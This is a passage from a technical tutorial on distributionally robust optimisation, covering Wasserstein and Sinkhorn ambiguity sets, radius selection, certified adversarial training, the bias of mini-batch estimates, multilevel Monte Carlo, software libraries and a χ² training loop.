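| 0.5 | DRO | 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.87 |

The reduction in worst-case loss is about the same size as the increase in average loss. DRO also does worse than ERM under random noise, even though that noise lies inside the ball. The worst case moves each input in the direction that increases the model's existing error on that example, which a noisier sensor would not do. Someone who expects only random noise should use a much smaller radius or model the noise directly.

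### When the ball changes nothing

Sometimes the penalty is the same for every candidate model. Suppose we estimate a location $\theta$ under the absolute loss $|\theta - x|$. Whatever $\theta$ is, the opponent can move every example away from it by $\varepsilon$, and no permitted move adds more than $\varepsilon$ to the average loss. The worst-case risk is therefore the average loss plus $\varepsilon$, so DRO returns the same estimate as ERM, the median, at every radius.

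Squared loss behaves the same way in a ball of order 2, because the root mean squared error rises by $\varepsilon$ for every candidate. In the two-group problem, the estimate therefore stays at 0.1 and the minority's loss at 0.81, however large the radius, so robustness to moved examples doesn't guarantee protection for a small group. By contrast, a χ² ball of radius 0.5 moved the estimate to 0.4 and cut the minority's loss to 0.36.

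### How large the radius has to be

To guard against sampling error, one could again make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution $P_0$, but in high dimensions the ball must then be very large. The probability in $P_0$ is spread over the whole space and must be moved to the training examples, even the nearest of which is far away. With $n$ training examples in $d > 2$ dimensions, the required radius shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$. In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as much data.

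*Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) warns that with scarce data such a radius can be excessively large and lead to overly conservative controllers. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy obtain a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ by asking for less. They require only that the ball contain some distribution under which the truly best parameter $\theta^*$ would be optimal. For a smooth convex loss, this means a distribution under which the average gradient at $\theta^*$ is zero. The smallest sufficient radius is

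$$R_n(\theta^*) = \min\big\{W(Q,\hat P_n) : \mathbb{E}_Q[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta^*;X)] = 0\big\}.$$

This is the robust Wasserstein profile function, and the radius is set to its 95% quantile. The function adapts Owen's empirical likelihood, with transport distance in place of likelihood.

Estimating a mean under squared loss shows the difference. The best parameter is the true mean, so the opponent only needs to shift the sample mean to the true mean. The smallest radius that allows this is the distance between the two means, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$ in any fixed dimension. In a ball of order 2, the average squared distance is then of order $1/n$, which is why papers that define the radius as a squared distance report that rate. The table is for data distributed uniformly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Its middle column is a lower bound, which holds because $n$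 small balls around the training examples can cover only a limited part of the cube's volume.

| Training examples | Radius needed to contain the true distribution | Profile radius for the mean, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at least 0.41 | 0.039 |
| 1,000,000 | at least 0.21 | 0.0012 |

The smaller radius gives a confidence region for the best parameter, and every solution of the DRO problem lies in that region. This guarantee is weaker than the one from a ball that contains $P_0$, because it doesn't bound the loss of every model at once. The quantile also usually depends on features of the distribution that one has to estimate, whereas the chi-squared limit for empirical likelihood doesn't.

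For the square-root lasso with $d$ predictors and confidence level $1-\alpha$, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy derive an explicit penalty under regularity conditions:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\pi}{\pi-2}\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2d)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this gives about 0.30 for 100 predictors and 0.40 for 10,000. They report that the rule performed similarly to cross-validation on simulated and real data, without the need to train at many values of the penalty.

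Choosing the radius for distribution shift still takes judgement, but it can be easier than for a divergence ball. An engineer who knows that a sensor drifts by up to half a degree can use half a degree as the radius, if the distance is in degrees. When several inputs have different units, though, the scale chosen for each matters as much as the radius.

### Adversarial training with a certificate

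Neural networks don't have an explicit norm penalty, so training has to search for the worst inputs. This resembles adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs changed on purpose to make it fail. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make the connection precise. They fix the price $\lambda$ instead of the radius, use squared distance, and repeat these steps:

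1. Draw a training example.
2. Starting from that example, use gradient ascent on the input to increase the loss minus $\lambda$ times the squared distance moved.
3. Update the model's parameters with the gradient of the loss at the moved input.

Ordinary adversarial training usually limits how far each example can move. A Wasserstein ball limits only the average distance, so the opponent can concentrate the movement on examples near the decision boundary. In the four-example classifier, a limit of 0.3 on each example lets the opponent cause only the nearest one to be misclassified. The error is then 25%, compared with 62.5% for the ball. A bound on the Wasserstein worst case therefore also covers attacks that move each example by at most the radius, though it can be much higher than those attacks require.

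The search in step 2 is reliable only if the loss is smooth in the input and $\lambda$ is larger than the loss's greatest curvature. The distance penalty then outweighs any upward bend in the loss, so the problem has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it quickly. Under these conditions, training converges at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a non-convex problem. A large $\lambda$ corresponds to a small radius, so the theory covers only modest robustness. Finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, which have kinks, and Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations.

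They also prove a certificate. If the loss is bounded, then with high probability and for every model, radius and price at once,

$$\sup_{W_2(Q,P_0)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;X)] \;\le\; \lambda\varepsilon^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\phi_\lambda(\theta;x_i) + \text{error},$$

where $W_2$ is the distance of order 2 and $\phi_\lambda$ uses squared distance. The error term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, with a constant that depends on the complexity of the model class. This avoids the $n^{-1/d}$ problem because only the average of $\phi_\lambda$ has to be close to its population value, while the empirical distribution as a whole can be far from $P_0$.

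In practice the certificate is weaker than the formula implies. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the error term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out of their plotted certificates. Computing the bound on a test set avoids this term, but the result then covers only perturbations of those test examples. The bound also depends on the search finding the true maximum. With the transport penalty they used for handwritten digits, the search problem was guaranteed to have a single peak for 98% of the training examples. If the search stops short of the maximum on some of the others, the computed bound is too low.

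In those 2017 experiments, every method, including ERM, classified at least 99% of the unperturbed test digits correctly. Robust training therefore sacrificed little average accuracy, although results on such an easy dataset are weak evidence about harder tasks. The DRO model made fewer errors than ERM and three other forms of adversarial training under small attacks, but more than those three under large attacks. Training it took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, similar to the other adversarial methods, because each parameter update needed 15 gradient steps on the input.

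### Smoothing the worst case with Sinkhorn balls

The worst-case distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the training data concentrates on a few exact points, which real shifts rarely do. A Sinkhorn ball discourages this by adding an entropy term to the transport cost. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Control Based on Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines the ball by the resulting distance, the Sinkhorn discrepancy, which depends on a regularisation parameter and reference distributions.

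Let $\kappa$ be that parameter and $\nu$ the reference distribution for where examples may go. The opponent now pays for the distance moved plus $\kappa$ times the KL divergence of each example's destinations from $\nu$. The calculation that produced the log-mean-exponential for a KL penalty applies again, and it replaces the highest value in the dual form with a soft maximum:

$$\lambda\kappa\,\log\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\nu}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta;X)-\lambda\,d(X,x_i)}{\lambda\kappa}\Big)\Big].$$

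In the four-example classifier at $\lambda = 1$, the opponent gains $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ by moving the second example to the boundary and 0 by leaving it in place. Suppose $\nu$ gives these two destinations equal probability. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the opponent moves 99% of the example's probability and the soft maximum is 0.43. With $\kappa = 1$, it moves 62% and the soft maximum is 0.28. As $\kappa$ goes to zero, the soft maximum approaches 0.5. This agrees with the 2026 control paper's result that Sinkhorn DRO becomes Wasserstein DRO in this limit.

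If $\nu$ is continuous, so is the worst-case distribution. But the empirical distribution then lies outside every Sinkhorn ball, because putting probability on single points makes the entropy term infinite. At a fixed $\kappa$, shrinking the radius doesn't recover ERM, and below some positive radius the ball is empty. $\kappa$ and $\nu$ are extra choices that affect the answer.

The soft maximum is also harder to estimate than an ordinary average, because it needs several random destinations for each training example and the logarithm biases estimates based on only a few. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, points out that earlier dual methods give the worst-case distribution only indirectly and that their analysis often requires a bounded loss. His algorithms instead sample from the worst-case distribution while training the model.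 They have theoretical guarantees and produce examples usable in stress tests.

### Moving examples or changing their weights

| | χ² or KL ball | Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|
| Shift it describes | Known kinds of example become more or less common | Inputs change, for instance through a new camera or a deliberate attack |
| Inputs outside the training data | Never | Any that the opponent can afford to reach |
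| What the modeller has to choose | A divergence and a radius | A distance between inputs and a radius |
| Two-group problem, squared loss | Estimate moves from 0.1 towards 0.5 | Estimate stays at 0.1 |
| Computation for a general loss | The training losses and a minimisation over one or two numbers | A search for the worst input near every training example |

Researchers disagree about which ball gives more plausible worst cases. Gao and Kleywegt criticise divergence balls with the example of a device that records images with too little contrast. They compare the recorded image's histogram of grey levels with those of the true image and of an image that is far too dark. The KL divergence from the recorded histogram is 5.05 for the true image but only 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball around the recorded histogram that contains the true one also contains the dark one. The Wasserstein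 distance is 30.7 grey levels for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, so a ball of radius 40 includes the true histogram and excludes the dark one. KL fails here because it only compares probabilities at the same grey level and doesn't account for levels 100 and 101 being nearly the same colour.

They also tested a newsvendor who faces demand between 0 and 100. The true demand followed a symmetric binomial distribution around 50, and the balls were large enough to contain it with 95% confidence. With KL in the swapped direction, the worst case put a large spike of probability at 100, especially with only 50 observations, although demand of 100 is practically impossible under the true distribution. The Wasserstein worst case was smooth, with plausible tails.

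In defence of divergence balls, the spike can't appear in an ordinary KL or χ² ball, or in any ball restricted to the sample. The test also used a radius large enough to cover the whole distribution, which is larger than a bound on the expected loss requires. And an odd worst case can still lead to a sensible decision, as in Scarf's newsvendor problem. Wasserstein balls have odd worst cases too. In logistic regression, the opponent approaches the worst case by moving a vanishing share of one example's probability infinitely far away, yet the result is an ordinary and often useful norm penalty.

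Transport also suits the image example because the shift there moves the values themselves, while reweighting suits changes in group shares. In the two-group problem, raising the minority's share from 10% to 40% means moving 30% of the probability by one unit, so a Wasserstein ball needs a radius of 0.3 to include this change. That ball also includes the distribution in which every example moves by 0.3, which is impossible when the only possible values are 0 and 1. A χ² ball of radius 0.5 includes the change in shares without adding new values. The better ball is the one that matches the expected shift, which for most subpopulation problems will be a divergence ball.

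## Training with mini-batches

With a divergence ball, finding the worst case requires only the training losses, with no search over inputs. But the worst-case weight of each example depends on the losses of all the others, and large models are trained on mini-batches, small random samples used to estimate the gradient with little computation. This estimate is correct on average for ERM but biased for DRO, so most DRO training algorithms are designed to remove the bias or keep it small. Below, $n$ is the number of training examples and $m$ the number in a batch.

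### The full-batch step

Without mini-batches, each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the loss of every training example.
2. Find the worst weights $q_1, \dots, q_n$ for those losses.
3. Compute the weighted gradient $g = \sum_i q_i \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; x_i)$ and move $\theta$ a short way in the opposite direction.

For CVaR, step 2 amounts to sorting the losses and filling the weights from the top. For a χ² ball, the weights are proportional to $(\ell_i - \tau)_+$, and bisection finds the threshold $\tau$ at which they use up the radius:

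$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\tau)_+^2 = (1+2\rho)\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\tau)_+\Big)^2.$$

For the losses 0 to 4 and a radius of 0.25, $\tau = 0$ makes both sides equal to 6. A χ² penalty gives a simpler condition, that the average of $(\ell_i - \tau)_+$ equals $\lambda$.

Step 3 treats the weights as constants, although they change with $\theta$. This is correct because the weights already maximise the loss, so a small change in them has no first-order effect. If the loss is convex, the proof takes one line. For any other model $\theta'$,

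$$\sup_q\sum_i q_i\,\ell(\theta';x_i)\;\ge\;\sum_i q_i^*\,\ell(\theta';x_i)\;\ge\;\sum_i q_i^*\,\ell(\theta;x_i)+g^\top(\theta'-\theta),$$

where $q^*$ are the worst weights at $\theta$. The worst-case risk therefore never falls below the straight line with slope $g$ through its value at $\theta$. A slope with this property is called a subgradient, and convex optimisation needs nothing more.

Sorting takes time of order $n\log n$ and bisection is similarly fast, so computing the $n$ gradients takes almost all the time in each step. To get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest worst-case risk, the method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ steps, and so $n\epsilon^{-2}$ gradients. Stochastic gradient descent for ERM needs only about $\epsilon^{-2}$ gradients, regardless of the size of the dataset.

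### Why a mini-batch is biased

Applying the three steps to a random batch as if it were the whole dataset can underestimate the worst-case loss on average. In the earlier example with losses 0 to 4, CVaR at level 0.2 is 4, because the worst fifth of the data is the example with loss 4. In a batch of two drawn with replacement, CVaR at this level is the higher of the two losses, which averages 2.8. The average rises to 3.584 for batches of five and about 3.73 for batches of ten.

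On average, the mini-batch value can't exceed the full-data value. A batch without any of the hardest examples puts its extra weight on easier ones, and no batch can make up for this by containing a loss above 4. The dual form gives the general reason. The full-data value is minimised over one threshold shared by all the examples, while each batch's value is minimised over its own threshold. The average of these separate minima can't exceed the minimum of the average.

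A low estimate can do harm when the shortfall differs between models, as it does in the two-group problem. There, CVaR at level 0.25 gives an estimate of 0.4 on the full data. Minimising the average batch value instead gives the following.

| Batch size | Estimate | Minority loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

With one example per batch, the method has nothing to reweight, so it reduces to empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Small batches therefore make training less robust than the chosen robustness level implies, and changing the batch size for speed also changes the trained model.

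Levy and colleagues bound how far the average batch value can fall below the true value. The bounds in the table are for losses between 0 and $B$ and omit constant factors.

| Objective | Bound on the bias | Increase in batch size that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | $B/\sqrt{\alpha m}$ | 4 times |
| χ² ball of radius ρ | $B\sqrt{(1+\rho)\log m\,/\,m}$ | Slightly more than 4 times |
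| χ² penalty with coefficient λ | $B^2/(\lambda m)$ | 2 times |

They prove that these rates are the best possible, up to constants and logarithms, when the loss takes only two values. Suppose the loss is 1 on 10% of the data and 0 elsewhere, so that CVaR at level 0.1 is 1. Batches of 500 then underestimate the CVaR by about 0.05 on average, and reducing this bias to 0.005 takes batches of 50,000. If the losses are spread out without large gaps, the bias shrinks like $1/m$ for all three objectives.

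### Stochastic gradients on the dual form

One way to avoid the bias is to stop letting each batch choose its own threshold. The dual form of CVaR,

$$\min_{\theta,\,\tau}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\big(\ell(\theta;x_i)-\tau\big)_+ + \tau\Big\},$$

is an ordinary average over the training examples, with $\tau$ as one extra parameter. Stochastic gradient descent therefore works even with one example at a time. If the example's loss is above $\tau$, the method moves $\theta$ against $1/\alpha$ times its gradient and raises $\tau$ by $\gamma(1/\alpha-1)$, where $\gamma$ is the step size for $\tau$. Otherwise it leaves $\theta$ alone and lowers $\tau$ by $\gamma$. The threshold settles where a fraction $\alpha$ of the losses lie above it.

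The drawback of the dual method is that its gradients are noisy. At $\alpha = 0.02$, only about one example in 50 changes the model, and its gradient is multiplied by 50. A mini-batch gradient is a weighted average of the gradients in the batch, so it is never longer than the longest of them. The guarantee for the dual method grows with $1/\alpha^2$ (or $1/\lambda^2$ for the χ² penalty), whereas the best methods achieve $1/\alpha$ and $1/\lambda$. Levy and colleagues tested this on handwritten and typed digits by lowering $\alpha$ from 0.02 to 0.0002, which enlarges the ambiguity set. The dual method kept pace with mini-batches for the smaller sets but fell further behind as the set grew. It was not much harder to tune, because the step size for $\tau$ made little difference.

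For a χ² ball, training with the dual form also requires learning $\lambda$. Each example's contribution to the derivative in $\lambda$ includes the term $(\ell_i-\tau)_+^2/(2\lambda^2)$, which can become very large when $\lambda$ is small. For a loss 2 above the threshold, the term is 0.5 at $\lambda = 2$ but 200 at $\lambda = 0.1$. Levy and colleagues cite a report by Namkoong and Duchi that the method fails to converge in practice. One can eliminate $\lambda$ algebraically, but the result contains the square root of an average, so estimating it from a batch introduces bias again.

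### Keeping a weight for every example

Primal-dual methods play out the game between the modeller and the opponent directly. The algorithm stores all $n$ weights and updates them gradually:

1. Draw a batch of examples with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$.
2. Move $\theta$ against the plain average of their gradients, since the sampling has already done the weighting.
3. Raise the weight of each drawn example in proportion to its loss divided by its current weight. The division corrects for drawing heavily weighted examples more often.
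4. Project the weights back into the ambiguity set.

For a χ² ball of radius $\rho$ around $n$ training examples, the algorithm is guaranteed to reach accuracy $\epsilon$ in about $(1+\rho n)\epsilon^{-2}$ gradient evaluations. This matches ERM when the radius is of order $1/n$, as it is when the ball is meant to account for sampling error. At a fixed radius, the number of gradients grows with the dataset, because the algorithm has to keep weights up to date even for examples it rarely draws.

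In the experiments of Levy and colleagues, the primal-dual method did better than mini-batches on the digits but clearly worse on ImageNet. They attribute the difference to how many examples still have a substantial loss late in training. Fewer than 100 of the 60,600 digits were misclassified, compared with more than 100,000 of the 1.2 million ImageNet images. The primal-dual method is also hard to tune. If the step size for the weights is too large, training typically converges to a poor solution instead of diverging, so the usual approach of lowering the step size until training is stable doesn't work. For the χ² ball, the best step size for the weights was $3\times10^{-7}$ on the digits and $3\times10^{-11}$ on ImageNet.

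### Large enough batches

The simplest approach is to accept the bias and choose a batch size that makes it small. If the bias is at most $\epsilon/2$ for every model, a model whose average batch value is within $\epsilon/2$ of the lowest possible has a worst-case risk within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible. Kawaguchi and Lu had already proposed training on only the highest losses in each batch, which is essentially this method for CVaR, though they did not make the connection.

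Levy and colleagues show that larger batches also reduce noise: for CVaR and the χ² penalty, the variance of the batch gradient falls like $1/m$, where $m$ is the batch size. Larger batches therefore allow longer steps, so the total work stays about the same over a range of sizes. The $1/m$ rate does not hold in general for a χ² ball. For every batch size, they construct a problem in which the variance is still of order $\rho$, because a small change in the batch can shift a lot of weight.

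### Multilevel Monte Carlo

A large batch is expensive if every step needs one. Multilevel Monte Carlo gets the same average gradient from mostly small batches by estimating how much the gradient changes each time the batch doubles. Write $G(S)$ for the robust gradient on a batch $S$. One step works as follows:

1. Draw a level $J$, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on, up to a maximum level that takes the remaining probability.
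2. Draw $2^J m_0$ examples, where $m_0$ is a small base size.
3. Compute $G$ on the first $m_0$ examples.
4. Compute $G$ on all $2^J m_0$ examples and subtract the average of $G$ on the two halves.
5. Divide this difference by the probability of the level, and add it to the result of step 3.

The difference in step 4 estimates the correction for doubling the batch, and the division in step 5 makes up for drawing that level only occasionally. On average, the estimate therefore equals the starting value plus all the corrections. For the CVaR values in the five-loss example, the average for batches of one is 2, and the first two corrections are 0.8 and 0.634. These add up to 3.434, the average for batches of four.

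With a base size of 10 and nine levels, the estimator has the same average as one computed from a batch of 5,120 examples, but uses only 100 examples per step on average. Some steps can be very large, because one step in 128 multiplies its correction by 256. Levy and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the gradient estimate does not grow too large for CVaR and the χ² penalty, but that it does for the χ² ball.

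### A doubling scheme for the χ² ball

The remaining option for the χ² ball is to use the penalty. The ball's worst-case risk is the minimum over $\lambda$ of the penalised value plus $\lambda\rho$, so one can use multilevel Monte Carlo to minimise over $\theta$ and $\lambda$ together. $\lambda$ needs a lower limit to keep the derivatives from growing without bound. Levy and colleagues show that restricting $\lambda$ to the range from $\epsilon/(2\rho)$ to $B/\rho$ adds at most $\epsilon/2$ to the minimum.

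The range of $\lambda$ is still so wide that the bound on computation for a single run is of order $\epsilon^{-5}$, worse than the $\epsilon^{-4}$ of plain mini-batches. The solution is to divide the range into intervals, each with an upper end twice its lower end, run the algorithm separately on each, and keep the model with the lowest estimated objective. Within an interval, one step size suits every value of $\lambda$. For losses between 0 and 4, a radius of 0.25 and an accuracy of 0.1, $\lambda$ lies between 0.2 and 16, which takes seven intervals. This reduces the bound on total computation to order $\rho\epsilon^{-3}$.

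A modeller with no particular radius in mind has little reason to do this. Levy and colleagues suggest tuning $\lambda$ directly on validation data instead.

### How many gradients each method needs

For convex losses, the table gives the number of gradient evaluations that guarantee a worst-case risk within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. It omits logarithmic and constant factors, including the range and steepness of the loss. ERM needs about $\epsilon^{-2}$ evaluations.

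| Method | CVaR at level α | χ² penalty λ | χ² ball of radius ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | $n\epsilon^{-2}$ | $n\epsilon^{-2}$ | $n\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Stochastic gradient on the dual | $\alpha^{-2}\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\lambda^{-2}\epsilon^{-2}$ | No guarantee |
| Primal-dual | $n\epsilon^{-2}$ | Not given | $(1+\rho n)\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Mini-batches, no smoothness assumed | $\alpha^{-1}\epsilon^{-4}$ | $\lambda^{-1}\epsilon^{-3}$ | $(1+\rho)\epsilon^{-4}$ |
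| Multilevel Monte Carlo | $\alpha^{-1}\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\lambda^{-1}\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\rho\epsilon^{-3}$, with doubling |
| Lower limit for any method | $\alpha^{-1}\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\lambda^{-1}\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\rho\epsilon^{-2}$ |

With all the constants set to 1 and an accuracy of 0.01, ERM needs 10,000 gradients and CVaR at level 0.1 needs 100,000. A χ² ball of radius 1 needs a million, and full-batch training on 1.2 million examples needs 12 billion. The factor $1/\alpha$ for CVaR is unavoidable in the worst case, because only a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples carry information about the objective. For the χ² ball, Levy and colleagues left a gap between the number of gradients their method needs and the lower limit.

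Mini-batches can achieve better rates than those in the mini-batch row. If the loss is smooth and the bias shrinks quickly enough, they also reach the optimal rates for CVaR and the χ² penalty.

### What the 2020 measurements found

Levy and colleagues timed the methods on the digit and ImageNet tasks described earlier. The table shows how long each method took on four CPUs to come within 2% of the best training objective for the χ² penalty. One epoch means computing as many gradients as there are training examples.

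| Batch size | ImageNet, epochs | ImageNet, minutes | Digits, epochs | Digits, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 850 | Not reached | Not reached |
| 50 | 5 | 116 | 107 | 24 |
| 500 | 5 | 29 | 104 | 5.8 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 16.5 | 131 | 4.4 |
| 50,000 | 22 | 50 | Not run | Not run |
| 150,000 | 26 | 55 | Not run | Not run |
| Full batch | 180 | 380 | 1,680 | 37 |
| Multilevel, base size 10 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

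On ImageNet, full-batch training took 23 times as many minutes and 36 times as many epochs as training with batches of 5,000. The number of epochs hardly changed for batch sizes between 50 and 5,000, as the variance result predicts, and the best step size grew in proportion to the batch size. Training times within that range differed because of parallel computation and the overhead of each update. These times were measured on 2020 hardware with a linear classifier, so the epoch counts are the more useful guide today.

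Multilevel Monte Carlo has the best theoretical guarantee but performed worst in these experiments. It did not reach the target within the 30 epochs allowed on ImageNet or the 300 allowed on the digits. It has almost no bias, but its noisy gradients slow it down, and the bias it removes mattered little. For the χ² penalty, batches of 10 were enough on ImageNet. The χ² ball needed larger batches, and on the digits, training with batches of 50 never reached the target.

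Mini-batches worked better than the bounds suggest, and Levy and colleagues tested two possible explanations. Either the batch values were closer to the true objective than the theory predicts, or they were far off but lowest at nearly the same model. They took the final models from training with batches of 10 and estimated the bias at many batch sizes. The bias was large for small batches, so the second explanation is right. They suspect that the bias is nearly constant across models but did not test this. It isn't constant in the two-group problem, so I would not assume it is constant for a new task without checking.

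For CVaR, the useful measure of batch size is $\alpha m$, the number of examples in a batch's worst fraction. On ImageNet at $\alpha = 0.1$, training took 20 epochs with $\alpha m = 1$ but 10 with $\alpha m = 5$. On the digits at $\alpha = 0.02$, it took 189 epochs with $\alpha m = 1$ and 115 with $\alpha m = 10$. It therefore seems sensible to have at least 5 to 10 examples in each batch's worst fraction.

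### Non-convex losses and newer algorithms

The same training step applies to neural networks, whose losses are non-convex, because the bias and variance bounds don't depend on convexity. But training is no longer guaranteed to get near the lowest worst-case risk. The usual guarantee is instead that it reaches a point where the objective is nearly flat.

Şen and colleagues use a standard result of this kind for their intersections of ambiguity sets. A loss is weakly convex if adding a large enough quadratic makes it convex. For such a loss, stochastic subgradient descent needs about $\delta^{-4}$ steps to make the gradient of a smoothed objective smaller than $\delta$. For a convex loss, about $\delta^{-2}$ steps bring the objective itself within $\delta$ of its minimum. They also maximise over inputs, so every step includes a maximisation that is non-convex in general. A divergence ball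 avoids this because it only reweights the training examples. Reweighting preserves weak convexity, so the $\delta^{-4}$ result also applies to the average batch value that mini-batch training minimises, although the bias remains.

More recent work mostly treats the problem as a game between the model and the weights, with both updated gradually. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* proves convergence for a momentum method that updates the two together. The error bound includes the divergence between the current weights and the worst-case weights for the current model. This divergence quantifies a risk in all such methods, which is that the weights lag behind the model and protect against its past weaknesses instead of its current ones.

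*A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) uses variance reduction, which combines new gradients with earlier ones to cancel some of the noise. One of its motivating applications is f-divergence DRO, in the form that Levy and colleagues use. *Differentially Private Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also requires that no single training record noticeably affect the result. DRO makes this harder because one example can have weight $1/(\alpha m)$ in a CVaR batch gradient, compared with $1/m$ under ERM.

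### Software

Levy and colleagues released PyTorch code that adds a robust loss to an existing training loop with three extra lines. It covers CVaR, smoothed CVaR, the χ² ball and the χ² penalty.

The broadest package is the Python library dro. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *DRO* as covering 14 formulations and nine types of model, in 79 combinations. The formulations include χ², KL, total variation, CVaR, Wasserstein and Sinkhorn sets, as well as versions of CVaR in which only the distribution of the inputs shifts, or only the distribution of outcomes given the inputs. The library fits linear and kernel models with a convex solver, trees with XGBoost or LightGBM, and neural networks with PyTorch. χ² and CVaR are available for all of these, but KL is not available for neural networks. Version 0.3.3 did not include group DRO, which the developers planned to add.

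The reported speed-ups for the convex solver range from 10 to more than 1,000 times over straightforward implementations of the same methods. These figures do not cover mini-batch training.

| Formulation, 10,000 examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 32 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Total variation | 45 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| CVaR with shifts in the inputs only | More than 2 hours | 2.7 seconds |

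The KL gain comes from giving the solver all the constraints at once rather than one by one, which leaves the problem unchanged. The last row also reflects an approximation, in which the library replaces the original variable for every pair of examples with two variables per example and a graph of near neighbours. This changes the problem, so it would be wise to compare the two formulations on a small sample first.

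Users of dro also need to convert the radius, because the library defines χ² without the factor 1/2. Its parameter `eps` is therefore $2\rho$. In the documentation's example, `eps` is 1, so $\rho = 0.5$, a radius that covers subpopulations with at least half the data.

For Wasserstein balls, Florian, Azizian and colleagues (2026), in *skwdro*, present a library that wraps existing PyTorch models.

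### A training loop

The loop below uses the χ² penalty, which has the smallest bias and needs no stored weights. A starting value for $\lambda$ can come from the standard deviation of an ERM model's losses, as described earlier.

```
choose λ, batch size m, step size, momentum 0.9

for each batch of m examples:
    L = list of the m separate losses        # do not average them

    # find τ so that the mean of max(L − τ, 0) equals λ
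    low  = min(L) − λ
    high = max(L)
    repeat 40 times:
        τ = (low + high) / 2
        if mean(max(L − τ, 0)) > λ:  low  = τ
        else:                        high = τ

    w = max(L − τ, 0)
    q = w / sum(w)
    treat q as constant                      # no gradient through q

    update θ with the gradient of sum(q × L)

every few epochs:
    compute all n training losses, without gradients
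    find q on the full data in the same way
    record the quantities listed below
```

For CVaR, one replaces the search for $\tau$ with a sort and gives weight only to the highest losses in the batch.

Two mistakes are easy to make in this loop. The first is letting the software differentiate through $q$. The last line of the update leaves out the penalty $\lambda D_f(q)$, so the gradient through the weights doesn't cancel, and training follows the wrong direction. The second is letting processors that share a batch each compute weights from their own part, which gives the estimate the larger bias of a smaller batch. In the two-group problem, a batch of eight split into four pairs gives an estimate of 0.19 instead of 0.38. The processors should pool their losses before computing the weights. A short final batch in each epoch causes a milder version of the same problem and can be dropped.

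These quantities are worth recording:

- **The objective on the full data**, $\sum_i q_i\ell_i - \lambda D_f(q)$. The batch values are too low on average, so they can't show how robust the model is.
- **The average training loss.** Its rise above the ERM model's average is what robustness costs on the training data.
- **The divergence of the full-data weights.** This is the actual radius, which can drift during training when $\lambda$ is fixed.
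- **The effective number of examples in a batch**, $1/\sum_i q_i^2$. The weights 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give 3.3 out of 5. If the number stays close to 1, single examples are driving the updates and the batch is too small.
- **The examples with the highest weights.** Looking at a few dozen of them shows whether training is concentrating on a real group or on mistakes in the data.
- **Validation loss, both on average and on a hard sample.** On the digits, CVaR models generalised best before epoch 50, although the training objective took more than 115 epochs to converge. Stopping on the training objective would have meant training for too long.

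To check whether the batch size is large enough, one can train briefly with twice the batch size and twice the step size, then compare the full-data objectives of the two settings after the same number of epochs. If the larger batch gives a clearly lower objective, bias from the smaller batch is probably affecting the model.

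## Outliers, wrong labels and classification error

Minimising the worst-case risk exactly can still produce a bad model. The worst-case weights depend only on the losses, and a high loss can come from a rare valid example or from a mistake in the data. A separate problem arises when the loss is classification error, because the worst-case risk then ranks classifiers in the same order as the average risk.

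### Mistakes gain weight too

In the two-group problem, suppose the 10% of points at 1 are recording errors and every true value is 0, so the best estimate is 0. ERM's estimate of 0.1 has a loss of 0.01 on the true values, while CVaR at level 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. CVaR's objective is the same whether the points at 1 are errors or a real minority, so the extra weight it puts on high-loss points, which helped the real minority, here moves the estimate towards the errors.

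Much lower error rates can also matter. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong, and those examples share a high loss while the rest share a low one. If each ambiguity set is just large enough to cover every 10% subpopulation, the opponent can raise the weight on the wrong labels to 10% under CVaR, 31% under χ² and 64% under KL.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested this sensitivity on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. They measured accuracy on average and on the worst of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. With the original 5,049 training examples, CVaR and χ² DRO did worse than ERM on both measures, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their training losses fell steadily, so the optimisation itself was working.

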